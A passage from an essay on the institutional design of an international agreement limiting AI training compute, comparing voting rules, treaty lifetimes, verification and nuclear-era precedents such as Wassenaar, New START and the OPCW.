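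Downs and his colleagues recommend starting with a small group of committed states, but this is hard to apply to AI because the states most willing to accept limits may not be the ones that build the most advanced models. Willing European governments could agree on strict rules and still leave most of the problem unsolved. The MIRI draft therefore starts with the two most capable countries, although they are rivals and neither currently wants a halt. This starting group would be small, as Downs and his colleagues recommend, but it would lack the shared commitment their argument depends on.

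A small core also has little time to grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. India waited seven years for admission to Wassenaar. An AI core would need to admit states faster, for example by automatically accepting any that pass a technical audit.

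A small group can help governments negotiate a larger one, even if they expect it to be only a beginning. Trager and his co-authors point out that a credible plan to go ahead without the reluctant states makes a broad agreement easier to reach, since those states can no longer stop the project by refusing.

### Should an AI agreement have an end date?

New START's fixed end date made it easy for the limits to lapse, which seems to count against fixed terms. Barbara Koremenos gave the best-known argument in their favour in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). Governments often cannot tell in advance who will gain most from an agreement, and one that fears a bad bargain may refuse to sign if the agreement is permanent. A fixed term lets governments see how the agreement works and then renegotiate the division of the gains. One of her examples was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which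 took effect in 1970 with a first term of 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

In her theory, the right length depends on several conflicting factors. Greater uncertainty about who will gain favors a fixed term. Difficult renegotiation favors a longer term or no time limit, and so does a noisy environment, in which governments need more time to tell the agreement's effects from chance. AI has a great deal of both uncertainty and noise, and renegotiation would also be difficult, not least because of the US Senate's two-thirds rule.

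Drafters can avoid part of the dilemma by giving parts of an agreement different lifetimes. The duties to accept inspections and to warn the other side of accidents could be permanent, because they do not become obsolete when models improve, while the numerical limits could expire after a short term. Wassenaar's members already do something similar when they attach an expiry date to a doubtful list entry.

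For a limit on computation, however, neither usual default is safe. If the limit expires when talks fail, nothing replaces it. If it stays the same, it becomes about three times looser each year. Drafters could instead write a schedule of reductions into the original text, as governments did when they phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. The ban might start at 10^24 operations and fall to a third of the previous figure every year:

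| Year | Ban on training runs above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 operations |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

The members would then need a decision only to depart from the schedule. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would become too strict, and developers would give their governments good reason to renegotiate it. No government would have to give up its veto. The drawback is that all members must accept the whole schedule at the start, when they know least about its effects.

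### Three designs and three shocks

The thought experiment below tests three imaginary AI agreements against events that damaged agreements in the earlier cases. Each imaginary agreement limits the size of training runs.

- **A consensus body** has 42 members, including the United States and China. Any of them can block a decision. Each government applies the limits at home, and the agreement has no end date.
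- **A US-China treaty** is legally binding for ten years. The two countries inspect each other's data centres, and a joint commission settles the details.
- **An open core** has 30 members and its own inspectors. The United States and China must both agree to any change in the main obligations. Technical annexes, which contain the thresholds, change by a two-thirds vote if at least one of the two countries votes yes.

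| Shock | Consensus body | US-China treaty | Open core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member blocks everything | New limits stop, old ones continue | All joint decisions stop, and the text binds until it expires | Annexes still change, main obligations do not |
| Taiwan crisis | Meetings and lists continue, cooperation between the rivals ends | Inspections and data exchanges stop | Inspections end in the rival countries and continue elsewhere |
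| Sudden jump in capability | Ten months or more to a new limit | Days if both agree, otherwise no change | An emergency limit in days, then a vote |

If one member of the consensus body blocked every decision, other governments could copy the blocked limits into their own laws, as they did with controls on quantum computers. The old limits would also stay in force, but they would be less useful than old limits on machine tools, because limits on computation become less effective every year. Under the US-China treaty, a country that refused to attend the commission would stop the commission's work completely.

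The open core does somewhat better. If China blocked everything, the United States and 19 other members could still tighten an annex. But China could ignore the new limit, and the United States might not want to vote for one that restrained only its own companies. A vote would have more effect if it concerned something the other members control, such as the sale of chip-making machines. Similarly, the OPCW's members succeeded over Russia's objection because they could do the work without Russia's help.

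If China blockaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the US-China treaty would be the most at risk. China has already broken off nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the two countries could stop exchanging data, as the US and Russia did under New START.

A pause in inspections would also do damage much sooner than it did under New START. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If a hall of 10,000 such chips ran at half that speed, it would reach the MIRI draft's ban in just over two days:

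10^24 / (10,000 × 0.5 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 202,000 seconds

Satellites could still count silos and submarines after New START's inspections stopped. They can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing, so confidence in a training limit could be lost within a week. At the same speed per chip, the 16 chips that the draft agreement allows outside monitoring would need about four years to reach the banned amount of training. If the agreement broke down, the danger would therefore come mainly from large data centres that were already known.

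The open core would keep its inspectors in 28 countries, but it would lose access to the two that matter most. What remained would probably resemble the Open Skies Treaty, which now lets mostly friendly states photograph one another's territory. The consensus body would probably keep meeting because membership requires so little. Whichever design governments chose, they could protect the emergency line between Washington and Beijing by putting it in a separate agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile warnings.

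In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and his co-authors quote an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a similar jump happened again, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 operations to stay equally strict.

The consensus body would need at least ten months to do this, and would then have to wait for national laws. The United States and China could do it in a day if their commission had the power and both wanted to, but the country that made the discovery might prefer to use it. In the open core, the head of the technical staff could lower the limit at once for 30 days, as in the MIRI draft, and the members would vote before the 30 days ran out. Making the change temporary and requiring a vote also offers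 some protection against hasty mistakes like the one on intrusion software, which Wassenaar's members needed four years to correct.

None of the three designs can respond to a discovery that stays secret. The open core's advantage depends on its staff learning of the jump, so its inspectors would need to test new models and talk to researchers as well as count chips.

### Would great powers agree to be outvoted?

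The open core does best in this test partly because it assumes that the United States and China would accept it, and that assumption is its weakest point. The two governments let other states outvote them on the list of monitored chemicals, but training thresholds affect an industry that both regard as central to their military and economic power. In that respect, the thresholds are more like warheads than chemicals. The White House has also said that it does not want its AI dialogue with China to lead to global governance.

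Requiring a yes vote from at least one of the United States and China would protect them from a coalition of smaller states, but not from each other. China and 19 other states could choose a limit that bound the United States. An American president could promise to accept such votes on minor technical definitions but refuse to accept them on the threshold itself.

Drafters who cannot remove the vetoes can still decide what happens when the parties fail to agree. They can schedule reductions that take effect without a vote, or require two approvals for a training run, so that it does not go ahead if one is missing. The great powers would give up less formal authority under these defaults than under majority voting, but their consent would still be hard to get. The MIRI draft would let a Chinese inspector stop a medium-sized training run in the United States, and an American inspector stop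 one in China. Each side could retaliate against the other's refusals until very little training took place in either country. MIRI's researchers might accept that outcome, but most governments would not.

### The countries that a two-party deal leaves out

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind the Taiwanese factories that make AI chips or the Dutch company whose machines those factories need. It also would not bind developers in other countries, who could keep training models while the two largest competitors paused.

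Scher and his co-authors suggest that an AI agreement handle Taiwan through an arrangement like the one that already exists for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid the question of Taiwan's legal status in normal times, but it might be one of the first things to fail in a crisis over that status.

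The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues reaches third countries without requiring them to join a US-China pact. It could work like aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter plane crashed shortly after take-off. The British government did not need a vote, because each government decides who may fly to and from its own airports.

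A blocking member can do little against such a scheme, since every large market can act on the common standard on its own. The scheme is more vulnerable to departures. Trager and his co-authors warn that if one key state left, others might follow and stop enforcing the trade rules. Software also crosses borders much more easily than aircraft. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not settle what armies and intelligence agencies may train.

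### Does verification matter more than voting?

Even a perfect voting rule does little good if members can cheat undetected. Wasil and his co-authors cite the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning. It employed more than 50,000 people from 1973 to 1991 in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The programme came to light only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A secret AI project could be much smaller. Scher and his co-authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable systems.

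Verification would rely on tracking chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and few companies make them. Inspectors would trace past chip sales, look for unusual power consumption and be stationed at large data centres. The parties to the agreement would also offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. It is uncertain whether these measures would find a data centre that a determined government had hidden, and the agreement would be hardest to verify in the two countries whose compliance mattered most.

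Verification should therefore come before voting rules in any negotiation, but the two are connected because someone has to decide when inspectors may enter. When one OPCW member demands a search of another, the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the draft's own Council must approve such searches. If that counts as a "proactive" decision, it needs consensus, and China could veto a search of a Chinese site. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each side's own intelligence gathering. The OPCW's default is still better, because the accused state may not vote and the search goes ahead unless 31 other members oppose it.

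### How far nuclear lessons apply to AI

All of this draws on agreements about physical weapons, and many researchers doubt that the comparison with AI works. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and the objections it collects are serious. AI is a general-purpose technology and mostly software, private companies develop it, and it changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown them what an atomic bomb could do.

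Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are very different. Researchers can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry over AI, and they can learn from that history what is likely to fail. It also gives them a reason to discuss ambitious ideas, since governments once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear activity under international control.

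Her answer is persuasive for general ideas but weaker for specific rules. Wassenaar's lesson is a general one that applies even if the technologies differ, because a single government can block a consensus decision whether the subject is lasers or language models. New START's limits survived after inspections stopped, but that depended on the technology, because states can watch missile silos from space and cannot easily load hundreds of warheads overnight. Designers of an AI agreement should not assume that its limits would also hold for a time without inspections.

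The nuclear powers also all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which, as Trager and colleagues note, made it easier to run the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leading AI states may lack such a common interest, since they are competing with one another over a technology they all want to sell. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If that is right, a limit proposed by whichever country is ahead in AI will look to its rival like an attempt to stay ahead, however well the drafters design the vote.
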